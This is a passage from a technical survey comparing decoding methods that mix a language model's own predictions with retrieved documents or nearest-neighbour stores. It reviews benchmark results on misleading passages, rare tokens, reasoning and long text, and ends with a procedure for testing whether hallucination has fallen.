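Routing can lower scores on ordinary question sets, where the passages are reliable. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.4% to 48.4%, Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B lost two to three points, and Llama3-8B gained almost five. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.8 points.

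Instruction-tuned models had less to gain, because they already followed correct passages well:

| Model | Method | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Ordinary | 92.5% | 0.8% | 89.8% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Routing | 86.8% | 24.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Ordinary | 77.0% | 0.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Routing | 59.2% | 11.0% | 62.3% |

Ignoring agreement cases, routing helps more than it hurts on Llama3-8B-Instruct once there is about one resistance case for every four correction cases. On Llama2-13B-Chat, it needs 1.7 resistance cases for each correction case, and more once the loss on agreement cases is counted. A search system that usually finds correct pages would do better without routing on Llama2-13B-Chat.

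### Re-tests of the earlier methods

Jiang and colleagues also tested CoCoA, which scored 1% on Llama3-8B's resistance cases. They class it as extrapolation, although Khandelwal and colleagues describe a mix whose exponent stays between 0 and 1. The discrepancy comes from CoCoA's public code, which, according to Jiang and colleagues, fixes the adaptive weight at 0.5 and then adds the difference between the source's and the model's log-probabilities. This gives a constant τ of 1.5, which is CAD with α = 0.5 and no gate. On Llama2-13B, the scores for this version of CoCoA and for CAD at that setting match to the last digit in all three cases.

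The two sets of scores differ on the other models, possibly because of a second quirk. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) found that the default settings of the released code suppress the token that ends an answer, which can force a short answer to run on. When they allowed the model to stop, CoCoA's exact-match score with Ministral-3-8B rose from 22% to 63% on passages that restated the right answer.

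The re-test therefore measured the released code and can't show how the published formula would handle resistance cases. A fixed even mix scored 42.5% on them with Llama3-8B, so a gate that actually interpolated might score far above 1%. The two papers' results also conflict for reliable passages. Khandelwal and colleagues reported that CoCoA raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 44.6% to 49.3%, while Jiang and colleagues measured a fall from 31.6% to 22.2%. Even their scores for ordinary decoding are 13 points apart, so the prompts or scoring probably differed too.

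For CAD and AdaCAD, an independent test points the same way as TriState-Bench. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a benchmark called GRACE from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. It asks the same question with right, missing or altered facts in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B knew the answers to 267 questions for which the supplied facts were wrong:

| Method | Right | Wrong |
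|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 11–13% | 19.9% |
| CAD | 11–13% | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 11–13% | 69.7% |

The remaining answers were abstentions. Ordinary decoding usually produced abstentions, and amplifying the document turned many of them into false statements. Yet AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods when the supplied facts were right.

GRACE also reports AdaCAD's weight, α, at the first token of the answer. On average, α was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong. The divergence that sets α was slightly higher for wrong documents than for right ones, but it did not indicate whether the model's own answer was a good alternative to the document's.

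### Going back to the model when the two sides nearly agree

Tao and Agrawal start from a narrower problem, in which a model answers correctly on its own and a document that adds nothing useful changes the answer. Their method, NWCAD, also runs the model with and without the document. At each token it applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the divergence is at most 0.3 and the model's margin is at least 0.30, use the model distribution.
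2. If the source's margin is at least 0.05, use the source distribution.
3. Otherwise, blend the two with an existing method, by default CoCoA.

In one of the paper's cases, the question is when the United States normalised relations with China. Without the document, the model correctly answers January 1, 1979. The document mentions a major announcement in 1978, and ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all switch to 1978, while NWCAD keeps the correct date.

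Under the first rule, NWCAD can keep the model's answer despite a substantial disagreement with the document. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.85 to one answer and 0.15 to another, and the document reverses those probabilities. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.27, so NWCAD keeps the model's answer. If the probabilities on both sides shift to 0.90 and 0.10, the divergence rises to 0.37 and NWCAD follows the document. NWCAD follows the document whenever the conflict is strong enough, however confident the model is, which is the wrong choice in a resistance case.

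The method's guarantee covers only single tokens. Under greedy decoding, whenever the first rule applies, the next token is the one the model would have chosen without the document, given the same text so far. The whole answer matches the model's own answer if the rule applies at every token. Once the document has supplied a token, the model continues from the changed text, so later uses of the rule no longer guarantee the original answer. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the rule applies when the model is right.

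### Does NWCAD protect correct answers?

The main evidence comes from three groups of 300 questions. The model answered the questions in the first two groups correctly on its own. The first group pairs them with documents that restate the answer, and the second with documents that suggest a wrong one. The third group contains questions that the model got wrong on its own but right with a helpful document. On Llama-3.1-8B, NWCAD scored 97% with restated answers, 89% with misleading documents and 97% with helpful ones.

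These groups suit the method unusually well. For the first two, Tao and Agrawal kept only questions on which the model's margin was at least 0.8 at each of the first eight tokens. The first rule requires a margin of only 0.30, so these questions already met half of the rule. For the third group, they kept only questions that the model answers correctly under ordinary decoding with the document, which is what the second rule chooses.

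They also tuned the thresholds on these groups with Llama-3.1-8B and held out no questions. The scores depend heavily on the thresholds. In a version with only the first rule's gate, increasing the divergence limit from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the score on misleading documents from 79% to 94% but lowered it on helpful ones from 90% to 45%.

Tests on unselected questions are a better check, but they conflict. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with misleading documents:

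| Test | Model alone | Ordinary use of the document | NWCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, exact match | 60.4% | 36.2% | 66.0% |
| Ablation on 100 questions, exact match | 50% | 29% | 31% |
| Answers judged by GPT-4o-mini | 40.8% | 51.3% | 52.2% |

In the ablation, the documents lowered the model's score by 21 points, and NWCAD recovered two of those points. In the main comparison, NWCAD did better than the model alone, which is surprising because nearly all these documents omit the right answer. Two tables on threshold settings give two more scores, 30% and 47%, for the same method, model and thresholds. Both percentages are consistent with using the full set of 763 questions, so sample size doesn't explain the gap.

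The judge's scores are also odd because documents written to mislead appear to have helped. Differences in wording and in how the software extracts an answer may account for some of this. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, for which the researchers did not tune the thresholds, NWCAD scored 46% in the main comparison, against 44% for the model alone and 36% for ordinary use of the document. NWCAD probably gives some protection against misleading documents, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the small ablation contradicts what its name implies.

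### Selecting one side or blending both

NWCAD blended the distributions on only 1–2% of tokens. On the misleading documents, it used the model for 74% of tokens, the source for 24% and a blend for 2%. Tao and Agrawal take this as a sign that most context-aware decoding is a choice between the model and the source.

The figure is low partly because the third rule applies only when the probabilities of the source's two leading tokens are within five percentage points of each other, and the gap is wider for most tokens in a short answer. Even so, a single token can decide an answer, and between 5% and 11% of answers contained at least one blended token.

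A better test is to remove blending altogether. In the 100-question ablation, this left three scores unchanged and raised the fourth by one point. But setting the source's margin to zero in the threshold tests also rules out blending, and the score on helpful documents was then 71%, compared with 97% at the usual 0.05. The scores for the zero setting are whole numbers, so they may come from a smaller sample. Neither result compares selection with a well-tuned interpolation, because the blend was CoCoA's released code.

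When only two tokens are plausible, selecting a side and blending the two are similar under greedy decoding, because an even mix, linear or geometric, picks the token preferred by the more confident side. Adaptive Regime Routing also compares the two sides' confidence. It differs from an even mix only in mild conflicts where the model is slightly more confident, when it may still follow the document. It should therefore do better than an even mix on correction and worse on resistance. This happened on three of the four models without instruction tuning, with Qwen2.5-7B the exception.

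With more than two candidates, a blend can choose a token that neither side ranks first. Suppose the model gives "Paris" 0.45 and "Nice" 0.40, while the source gives "Lyon" 0.45 and "Nice" 0.40. An even linear mix selects "Nice". This helps if each side ranks a different wrong token first and the correct one second, but it can also favour a vague word that fits both answers.

Selecting one source for each token leaves both distributions intact, but it can still combine two true fragments into a false answer. If the document supplies "Alexander" from "Alexander Fleming" and the model supplies the next token, the name might continue as "Alexander Graham Bell". Choosing one source for the whole answer would avoid this, but the system could no longer take a date from the document and the surrounding sentence from the model.

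Other systems combine the two approaches. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) first classifies the whole input with a predictor. If the predictor detects no conflict, the system decodes greedily, and otherwise it applies an adaptive form of CAD. This limits the harm CAD does to easy questions, but the conflict branch still pushes the output towards the document. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps continuous weights and uses two kinds of confidence, one computed once per document and the other recomputed from entropy at every token.

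On current evidence, selection is the safer default when one side is clearly irrelevant, because it can ignore that side completely. When the two sides really conflict, choosing the right side matters more than the formula, and none of these gates can do that reliably.

### Why the more confident side may be wrong

A clearly worded false passage can make the source confident, and TriState-Bench contains many such passages. They differ from true ones mainly in the name, so "John Adams served as the first president" is as easy to copy as the same sentence about George Washington. The name's probability falls only if the model's own knowledge counteracts the passage, and the instruction to use only the references tends to weaken that effect.

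The two top probabilities are also on different scales. Suppose that, in some collection, answers are right 60% of the time when the source gives them a probability of 0.97, and 85% of the time when the model gives them 0.80. The model is then the better choice despite its lower probability. Estimating these accuracy rates requires earlier questions with known answers, and the rates may change with the subject, the prompt or the quality of the documents.

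Pham Van and Tran turn the last point into a formal argument. If deployments differ only in how often the documents are right, any fixed rule's average score changes linearly with that frequency, from its score on wrong documents to its score on right ones. The best achievable score at each frequency forms a curve that lies on or above every such line. Adaptive Regime Routing and NWCAD are fixed rules in this sense, so neither can be best for both checked manuals and forum posts unless someone changes its settings.

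Their own system works on whole answers. The model first writes down what it knows, and a small trained classifier then estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is right. For answers that come from the document, the system adjusts P to the share π of documents that the user expects to be right:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

Here logit x = log(x / (1 − x)), and π₀ is the share in the training data, 25%. If P is 0.5, the adjusted probability is 0.9 when three quarters of the documents are right and 0.25 when a tenth are. The system gives its most probable answer if the probability exceeds one half, and otherwise abstains.

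On the 267 questions with wrong facts, this system was right on 32.2% and wrong on 16.5%, better than all three decoding methods. But it needs a realistic value for π, and the classifier's estimates did not transfer well. On ClashEval, a separate set of questions with mostly altered documents, the classifier gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18% of the time.

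## How mixing fails in long text, on reasoning and on rare facts

Most of the tests so far use short answers, where a gate only has to get a few tokens right. In a longer answer, an early mistake can affect everything after it, and some questions need a conclusion that no stored sentence states. Researchers have studied these problems most closely in kNN-LM, which looks up similar stored contexts and mixes in their next tokens at a fixed weight.

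### Lower perplexity without better text

Shufan Wang (not the Wang of AdaCAD), Song and colleagues (2023) tested whether kNN-LM's lower perplexity leads to better writing in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*. They gave each system the first 128 tokens of 5,000 WikiText-103 passages and had it write the next 256 tokens of each. Two systems were versions of kNN-LM with λ at 0.25. The third, TRIME, trains the language model and its retrieval together. Each cell shows the score without the store, then with it.

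| System | Perplexity on real text (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) | Overlap of names (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM with GPT-2 | 14.8 → 12.6 | 77.7 → 79.2 | 14.2 → 13.1 |
| Original kNN-LM | 18.0 → 16.1 | 89.5 → 90.7 | 12.1 → 9.8 |
| TRIME | 17.0 → 15.5 | 90.6 → 87.3 | 11.3 → 9.8 |

MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human ones. It barely changed for kNN-LM and fell for TRIME. The last column compares the names in the generated text with those in the real continuation, as a rough check for invented people and places. This score fell for all three systems, although one might expect retrieval to supply the right names. Because it compares only names, it penalizes true sentences about someone else and misses false ones about the right person.

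Three English teachers and editors also compared 45 pairs of continuations from plain GPT-2 and from GPT-2 with the store (kNN-LM). They preferred plain GPT-2 51% of the time. All three agreed on only 17 pairs, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Both versions made gross errors. Plain GPT-2 wrote that a man born around 1584 worked as a secretary until 1742. kNN-LM wrote that a northbound road curved both northeast and northwest, then changed the subject to a medieval battle.

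The result held for other selection rules and for a store of novels. But the models had at most 247 million parameters, and the raters often had to choose between two bad texts.

### Why scoring text differs from writing it

Mixing lowered the probability of the actual next token in 58% of cases and raised it in 42%. Perplexity still improved because linear mixing caps the loss on any one token but allows much larger gains. With a weight of λ = 0.25 on the neighbours, the mix keeps at least three quarters of the model's probability, so the loss is at most log(4/3), or 0.29 nats. If the model assigns the right token a probability of 0.001 and the neighbours assign it 0.8, the mix assigns it 0.20, a gain of 5.3 nats, which is enough to offset eighteen losses of the maximum size.

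In one of the paper's examples, a racing team takes "until the middle of the season", and the next word is "to". The model gave "to" a probability of 0.78, and mixing reduced it to 0.64, so the neighbours' probability for it was only about 0.22. A drop like this does little harm when the test supplies "to" anyway.

When a system generates text, no correct token replaces its mistakes, which also let infini-gram's text drift off topic. At λ = 0.25, about 64 of 256 sampled tokens come from the neighbours. The model may have chosen most of these anyway, but any bad one stays in the text.

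Wang and colleagues also found that the entropy of the neighbours' distribution rose faster than the model's as the text grew longer. They suggest that the search becomes less reliable because the stored states come from human text, while the queries increasingly come from text the system wrote. This explanation is plausible, but the measurement shows only that the neighbours agreed less, not that they were wrong more often. The pattern may also depend on the source and the selection rule, since Liu and colleagues found longer phrase matches in greedily decoded text than in human text.

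They also hypothesise that mixing makes it harder to recover from a strange token. A language model alone can often return to sensible text because it attends mostly to recent words, but the retrieved neighbours may resemble the strange passage and pull the text back towards it.

Training the model with its retrieval, as TRIME does, didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found that the λ with the lowest perplexity wasn't the one with the best MAUVE score, and they suggest using the neighbours only when retrieval confidence is very high. But even a fixed weight raised factual scores in NEST's biography tests, perhaps because NEST searches only passages already retrieved for the prompt. Mixing can therefore help with long factual text, but lower perplexity is poor evidence that it will.

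### How one wrong token changes later lookups

Suppose a system is writing about a novelist born in Vienna and wrongly copies "Venice". Infini-gram then searches for text ending in "was born in Venice", which the corpus probably continues with "Italy". A neighbour search shifts in the same way, because the hidden state reflects all the text so far. Both methods now retrieve continuations that fit the false sentence.

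The gates described earlier would have trouble detecting this error. The model also gives "Italy" a high probability after "Venice", so its entropy is low and the two distributions diverge little. The match is long and the neighbours are close, so a gate based on retrieval quality may even raise λ. The best chance to correct the error was at the word "Venice".

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how errors follow one another in models without retrieval. The models wrote long answers, and Claude used web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. The table covers only answers from Qwen3 models that contained both kinds of claim.

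| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The bigger models made fewer errors in both columns, although the paper uses the rising ratio as part of its case that they are less reliable. The ratio also can't measure how much one error causes the next, because adjacent claims often concern the same part of a topic. A model that has learned little about a novelist's childhood will probably get several facts about it wrong. Leaving out answers with only one kind of claim controls for the difficulty of the whole topic, but not for the difficulty of its parts.

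The study's timing results are more relevant to gates. Entropy jumped at the start of the first unsupported claim, then lost half of that rise in less than one token. Divergence from a larger model took about three tokens to lose half of its rise. An entropy gate therefore has very little time to react, and smoothing, as in CoCoLex, could use up most of that time.

Chakrabarti also tried to stop the errors from spreading by running a larger model alongside the smaller one. When the smaller model gave too little probability to the larger model's top token, the method made the gap between the two models' log-probabilities more even across candidate tokens, while keeping the average gap the same. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%.

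These figures are optimistic because they come from the best of a dozen settings for each model, chosen after the results were known. Four of the six models also had only 20 to 23 answers each. The method needs a stronger model at every step, and the paper calls the result a ceiling rather than a usable decoding rule. Still, on those four models, settings meant to make the gap less uniform gave little or no benefit, so an arbitrary disturbance to the text probably wouldn't have produced the improvement.

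A second experiment is less convincing. It changed only the tokens between two consecutive unsupported claims, and 21–60% of the second claims became supported. But the experiment used only answers whose second claim was unsupported, so any change to the wording could only improve the result.

### Reasoning

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested kNN-LM with the newer models Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They built two stores, one from 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews and one from 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. Each store lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other. With Llama-2-7B, for instance, the general store lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.6 to 9.7 but raised it on mathematics from 7.9 to 8.8.

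The researchers expected the stores to help on "memory-intensive" tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, where matching familiar patterns may be enough. They report gains on eight of nine datasets when the better store is counted for each. The general store alone raised Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on the nine by about half a point and left Llama-3-8B's almost unchanged. One of the larger gains came from using mathematics textbooks to classify film reviews. The researchers examined an example of this kind and judged the correct answer to be largely a coincidence.

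On questions that need reasoning, the general store usually lowered scores:

| Test | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 22.7 → 22.5 | 25.1 → 24.5 | 21.0 → 20.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.8 → 38.3 | 44.9 → 43.9 | 46.4 → 46.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.8 → 12.1 | 45.7 → 44.3 | 36.3 → 36.5 |

Most of the losses are a point or less, so these results are better evidence that the store didn't help than that it did serious damage. The mathematics store didn't help on GSM8K either.

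One error shows how a lookup can go wrong when a question has two conditions. The question asks for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and was a guest in *Twin Peaks*. The model alone correctly answered Don S. Davis. The mixed system retrieved neighbours from sentences about the *Stargate* cast and answered Michael Shanks, who meets only the first condition. Wikipedia contains both facts, but in separate paragraphs, and a search for the next token finds contexts that resemble one part of the question.

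Another question asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK. The closest neighbour was a news story in which "Supermarket giant" came just before "Asda", and the mixed system changed the correct answer, Tesco, to Asda. A third question asked how many musical instruments someone had, given three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The neighbours included sentences about delivery routes and passwords that also continued with a number, and the mixed system changed the answer from the correct 11 to 10.

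Geng and colleagues tested whether better retrieval would help by building stores from the question sets themselves, including the test questions, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. With Llama-3-8B, the score rose from 25.1 to 49.9 on HotpotQA, from 23.6 to 46.4 on Natural Questions, and from 55.8 to 95.6 on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The scores on the first two sets roughly doubled, so poor retrieval was a large part of the problem, though Geng and colleagues emphasise that many answers were still wrong.

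The mixing weight may explain some of the remaining errors. In the main experiments, the researchers considered only λ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At λ = 0.3, even neighbours that give the right token a probability of 1 can't correct the model if its own probability for a wrong token is more than 0.43 higher than for the right one. If the test with perfect retrieval used the same range, some of its failures came from the low weight rather than an inability to reason.

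In a separate test with the general store, the researchers searched for the λ that gave correct answers the highest probability on HotpotQA and OpenBookQA, and found that it was close to zero. This is strong evidence against using a fixed weight with that store, but a gate might still identify individual tokens where the neighbours help.

There is little direct evidence from larger or more recent models. *kNNProxy*, from April 2026, still cites weak multi-step reasoning as a limit of kNN-LM, but it relies on earlier studies. A stronger model would probably make fewer reasoning errors by itself, but it would then have more correct answers that a bad retrieved neighbour could make wrong.

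### Rare tokens and rare facts

A common argument for an external store is that it contains rare facts that the model didn't reliably learn in training. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, tested a version of this argument by measuring whether kNN-LM helps with rare tokens. They re-split WikiText-103 so that the test articles contained more rare phrases, and used GPT-2 XL, whose training data excluded Wikipedia. Mixing lowered perplexity by 25% on the original test text but by only 9% on the new one.

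When the correct token appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours gave it less probability, on average, than the model did. The gap was widest for tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times. The table gives examples from the paper.

| Correct token | Times in the store | Probability from neighbours | Probability from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
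| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| song | 67,141 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Even with 1,024 neighbours, the search missed more than half the time when a token appeared fewer than ten times in the store. When the search did find the token, five stored copies could fill at most five of the 1,024 places, so they had to be much closer than the other neighbours to give the token a high probability.

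Nishida and colleagues found three likely reasons for the misses:

- The stored states for a rare token are scattered unevenly, so a new context may be far from all of them.
- For tokens that appear fewer than ten times, the nearest stored state usually belongs to a different token.
- Compressing the store distorts the states of rare tokens more than those of common ones.

Compression is probably a minor cause, since its error correlated only weakly (−0.20) with the benefit of mixing. Changing the number of neighbours or the temperature didn't solve the problem. The paper proposes giving rare tokens more weight and adjusting the states for token frequency, but tests neither.

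A rare token isn't the same as a rare fact, though. The year an obscure bridge opened may be a common token, while "intoxicated" is rare but can be predicted from ordinary knowledge of English. *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of facts that the neighbours helped with. They raised the probability of "1906" as the launch year of HMS *Dreadnought* from 1.6% to 41%, and that of "Jacobi" after "Mark Strong and Derek" from 0.1% to 9%. In the same table, the neighbours did worse than the model on a function word, giving "on" in "role on the television series" a probability of 8%, compared with the model's 46%.

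These are selected examples, as were the cases that led Khandelwal and colleagues to think kNN-LM helped with rare patterns. The examples are consistent with the averages if the neighbours help a lot on a few facts and do slight harm on many other tokens. A gate could exploit that only if it could detect the useful cases without access to the answer.

### Stitched sources, repetition and outdated text

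kNN-LM makes a new search at every token, and nothing ties one search to the document that supplied the last token. A sentence can therefore take a name from one article and a date from another. The system's fluency hides the join, because the model gives the second token a reasonable probability after the first. Copying longer stretches, as NEST does, reduces the number of joins.

Copying can also create loops. If the end of a copied passage resembles its beginning, the next search may return the same passage. One kNN-LM continuation in the study by Wang and colleagues repeated the heading "ZAPU retreat". But mixing made GPT-2's text less repetitive overall, lowering the score for repeated four-token phrases from 9.7 to 6.7. A strong repetition penalty would prevent loops, but it would also make a system less likely to repeat a name.

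An outdated store causes a different kind of error, because a sentence about a country's previous president may resemble the current text as closely as one about the new president. Deleting or dating entries is simpler than retraining a model. But favouring recent text, as Abu-Shaira and Shi's system does, doesn't help when a new page is false.

### Training a model to replace the lookup

Cao and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of neighbour search without searching during decoding. They ran the search once over a training corpus, then trained a small language model to predict the neighbours' distributions. The training objective was half matching those distributions and half predicting the real next token. During decoding, the small model's predictions replace the source distribution in an ordinary linear mix.

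On WikiText-103, the neighbours lowered GPT-2 small's perplexity from 24.9 to 15.6, and the trained memory lowered it to 13.4. In the *Dreadnought* example, the trained memory gave "1906" a probability of 99% and kept "on" at 40%. The second half of the objective may have prevented the harm that raw neighbours do to ordinary words.

In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained memories of up to 6.9 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The results below are for Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, with and without a memory of the same size.

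| Test | Model alone | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 22.2 | 25.6 |
| HotpotQA | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| HaluEval (recognising hallucinated answers) | 40.5 | 44.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 28.5 | 27.8 |

The gain on HotpotQA suggests that mixing in this kind of knowledge doesn't have to cause the losses that Geng and colleagues found. But the memory doubled the number of parameters. A fairer comparison used Qwen3-1.7B on biology tasks. The model scored 5.4 alone, 13.0 when mixed with a second model trained in the ordinary way on the same text, and 23.2 when mixed with the memory.

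The scores on false statements are less encouraging. At all three sizes tested, TruthfulQA scores fell slightly and HaluEval scores rose, but the HaluEval scores stayed below 50%, the score expected from guessing on a balanced yes-or-no test.

A trained memory also lacks some advantages of a store. It can't show which document a token came from, and correcting an outdated fact requires more training. In one test, the biology memory exactly completed 56.5% of hidden four-word phrases from its training text, compared with 22.6% for the model with ordinary training. Such strong recall is useful when the text is right, but it would probably preserve the text's mistakes too.

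### Storage, speed and access to probabilities

In 2019, Khandelwal and colleagues listed shrinking the store as future work. Cao and colleagues report that the uncompressed store for WikiText-103 takes up nearly 500 gigabytes. The compressed general store in the study by Geng and colleagues took 44 gigabytes for 2.2 gigabytes of text, or about 72 bytes per token. A trained memory moves much of this storage to the preparation stage. Wei and colleagues searched 207 billion stored states and saved an average of 65 token probabilities for each, or roughly 80 terabytes before training starts. *MLP Memory* uses a simpler network that takes the main model's hidden state directly as input, but it also has to learn from neighbour distributions prepared in advance.

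Speed depends on the source. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, Cao and colleagues measured these times relative to the model alone:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Trained memory of 0.5 billion parameters | 1.28 |
| Retrieval in the prompt | 1.51 |
| kNN-LM | 2.17 |

In methods such as CAD, the model's two runs can happen in parallel on separate hardware, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Any extra time or computation per token matters more in long reasoning. Infini-gram's lookups alone would take half an hour for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning.

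Limited access to the model can rule out mixing. Many commercial interfaces return only text, or text with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, instead of the full next-token distribution. kNN-LM also needs the model's hidden states, which a text interface doesn't provide. Even with some probabilities available, an outside program would have to request one token, mix the distributions, add its choice to the text and send another request, hundreds of times for one answer.

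A short list of the model's top token probabilities is enough for some mixing formulas but not others. Suppose an interface returns the top twenty tokens, the least likely at 0.001, and the source gives 0.9 to a token that isn't on the list. The model's probability for that token is between 0 and 0.001. With even linear mixing, the result is between 0.450 and 0.4505, so the missing value hardly matters. With even geometric mixing, the token's score before rescaling is 0.03 if the model gave it 0.001, but 0.0003 if the model gave it one in ten million. Extrapolation is even more sensitive because it divides by the unknown probability. Users who see only this list could therefore approximate a linear gate, but most methods that compare runs with and without documents need the model's full output.

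## Testing whether hallucination has fallen

A mixing method can lower a hallucination score without correcting any false statements if the system refuses more questions or writes shorter answers. The improvement may also come from something other than the mixing, such as extra examples or a different selection rule. Most published tests fail to rule out at least one of these explanations.

### A test procedure

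A test that could rule them out would go roughly as follows:

1. Decide which fault to measure. Factual errors need a true reference, while unfaithful statements need only the supplied evidence.
2. Collect questions like those users will ask, with the documents that the search system really returns, and set some aside for tuning.
3. Ask the model every question without documents, and check the documents by hand. This gives the number of correction, resistance and agreement cases.
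4. Tune each system on the questions set aside, allowing the same number of trials for each, and then fix the settings.
5. Run every system on the remaining questions with the same documents, examples and selection rule.
6. Count the correct, wrong and refused answers per 100 questions, and record the average length.

| Compare the gate with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The model alone | Whether the outside evidence helps |
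| Retrieval in the prompt | Whether mixing improves on the usual method |
| A tuned fixed weight | Whether the gate improves on plain mixing |
| A shuffled gate | Whether it matters which tokens get a high weight |
| An ideal gate that knows the answer | How much a better gate could still gain |

A shuffled gate draws its source weights at random from those the real gate produced. The average and spread stay the same, but the weights no longer depend on the text. If the shuffled gate does as well as the real one, the benefit comes from the overall level of the weights. Santosh and colleagues' tests of CoCoLex couldn't rule this out, because they compared the gate with a fixed weight much higher than the gate usually produced.

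For each question, an ideal gate would choose correctly between the model's answers with and without the passage. Jiang and colleagues tested Llama3-8B both ways on TriState-Bench. Averaging the better score in each of the benchmark's three cases gives 80.7%, so an ideal gate would score at least that. Ordinary decoding with the passage scored 42.9% and their routing method scored 61.7%, so routing closed at most half of the gap between ordinary decoding and an ideal gate.

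Comparing two systems question by question also helps. Suppose a gate gets ten more answers right out of 1,000. The improvement is probably real if the gate corrected ten answers and spoiled none, but chance could easily explain it if the gate corrected 60 and spoiled 50. Tao and Agrawal measure the harm directly, as the accuracy lost on questions the baseline answers correctly. The number of corrected answers should be reported alongside that loss, since accuracy on those questions cannot rise.

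### Refusals and length

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced PreciseWikiQA, a set of short factual questions that a language model generates from Wikipedia pages. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model attempts, so refusals don't count. The last two columns below convert the published rates for two older models into answers per 100 questions.

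| Model | Hallucination rate | Refused | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 26.8% | 56.8% | 31.6 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 4.1% | 52.6 | 43.3 |

GPT-4o's hallucination rate was less than twice Llama's, but it gave almost four times as many wrong answers, along with 21 more correct ones. Llama is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about two thirds as much harm as a correct answer does good.

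Refusals can also lower one hallucination rate and leave another unchanged. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studies how often models invent software packages when writing code. Refusal rates ranged from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.5% for GPT-5.4-mini at minimal reasoning effort. A refusal names no packages, so it lowers the share of responses that contain an invented name but doesn't affect the share of package names that are invented. If 10% of a model's answers contained an invented name when it didn't refuse, refusing 31.5% of requests would lower the share across all responses to 6.9%.

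Shorter answers have a similar effect. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026), two methods for describing images had the same hallucination score, 4.4. That score alone would not show that one method covered the objects in the image better, scoring 50.8 with an average of 102 words, while the other scored 34.9 with 69 words.

### GRAD as a worked case

Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *GRAD*, published a mixing method in November 2025 that they tested on PreciseWikiQA. GRAD builds its source from 100 example questions with answers. It runs the model over them once and, for each pair of neighbouring tokens, adds the model's logit for the second token to a table. If "born in" occurs five times, the entry for "in" after "born" is the sum of five logits. During decoding, the system looks up the last token and computes

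score(w) = model logit(w) + α × table(last token, w)

with an entry of zero for pairs that never occurred. (The system first rescales the table to match the size of the model's logits, although the printed formula has the rescaling ratio upside down.)

GRAD uses the same α at every token, whatever the model's confidence or its disagreement with the table, so it is a fixed-strength method even though the A stands for "adaptive". Its table also uses only one token of context, so after "in" it can't distinguish a birthplace from a date.

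Converting the published rates gives these results per 100 questions:

| Model | Decoding | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Greedy | 20.5 | 77.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | GRAD | 27.4 | 65.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Greedy | 19.2 | 45.5 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRAD | 20.2 | 41.5 | 38.3 |

On Llama3.2-3B, wrong answers fell by 11.9 per 100 questions, while correct answers rose by 6.9 and refusals by 5.0. We can't tell from these totals whether the model now refuses questions it used to get wrong, so they aren't enough to support Nguyen and colleagues' interpretation of the extra refusals as better calibration. On Qwen2.5-3B, wrong answers fell by less, and refusals accounted for three quarters of the fall. Correct answers rose by one per 100, or ten questions in a test of 1,000.

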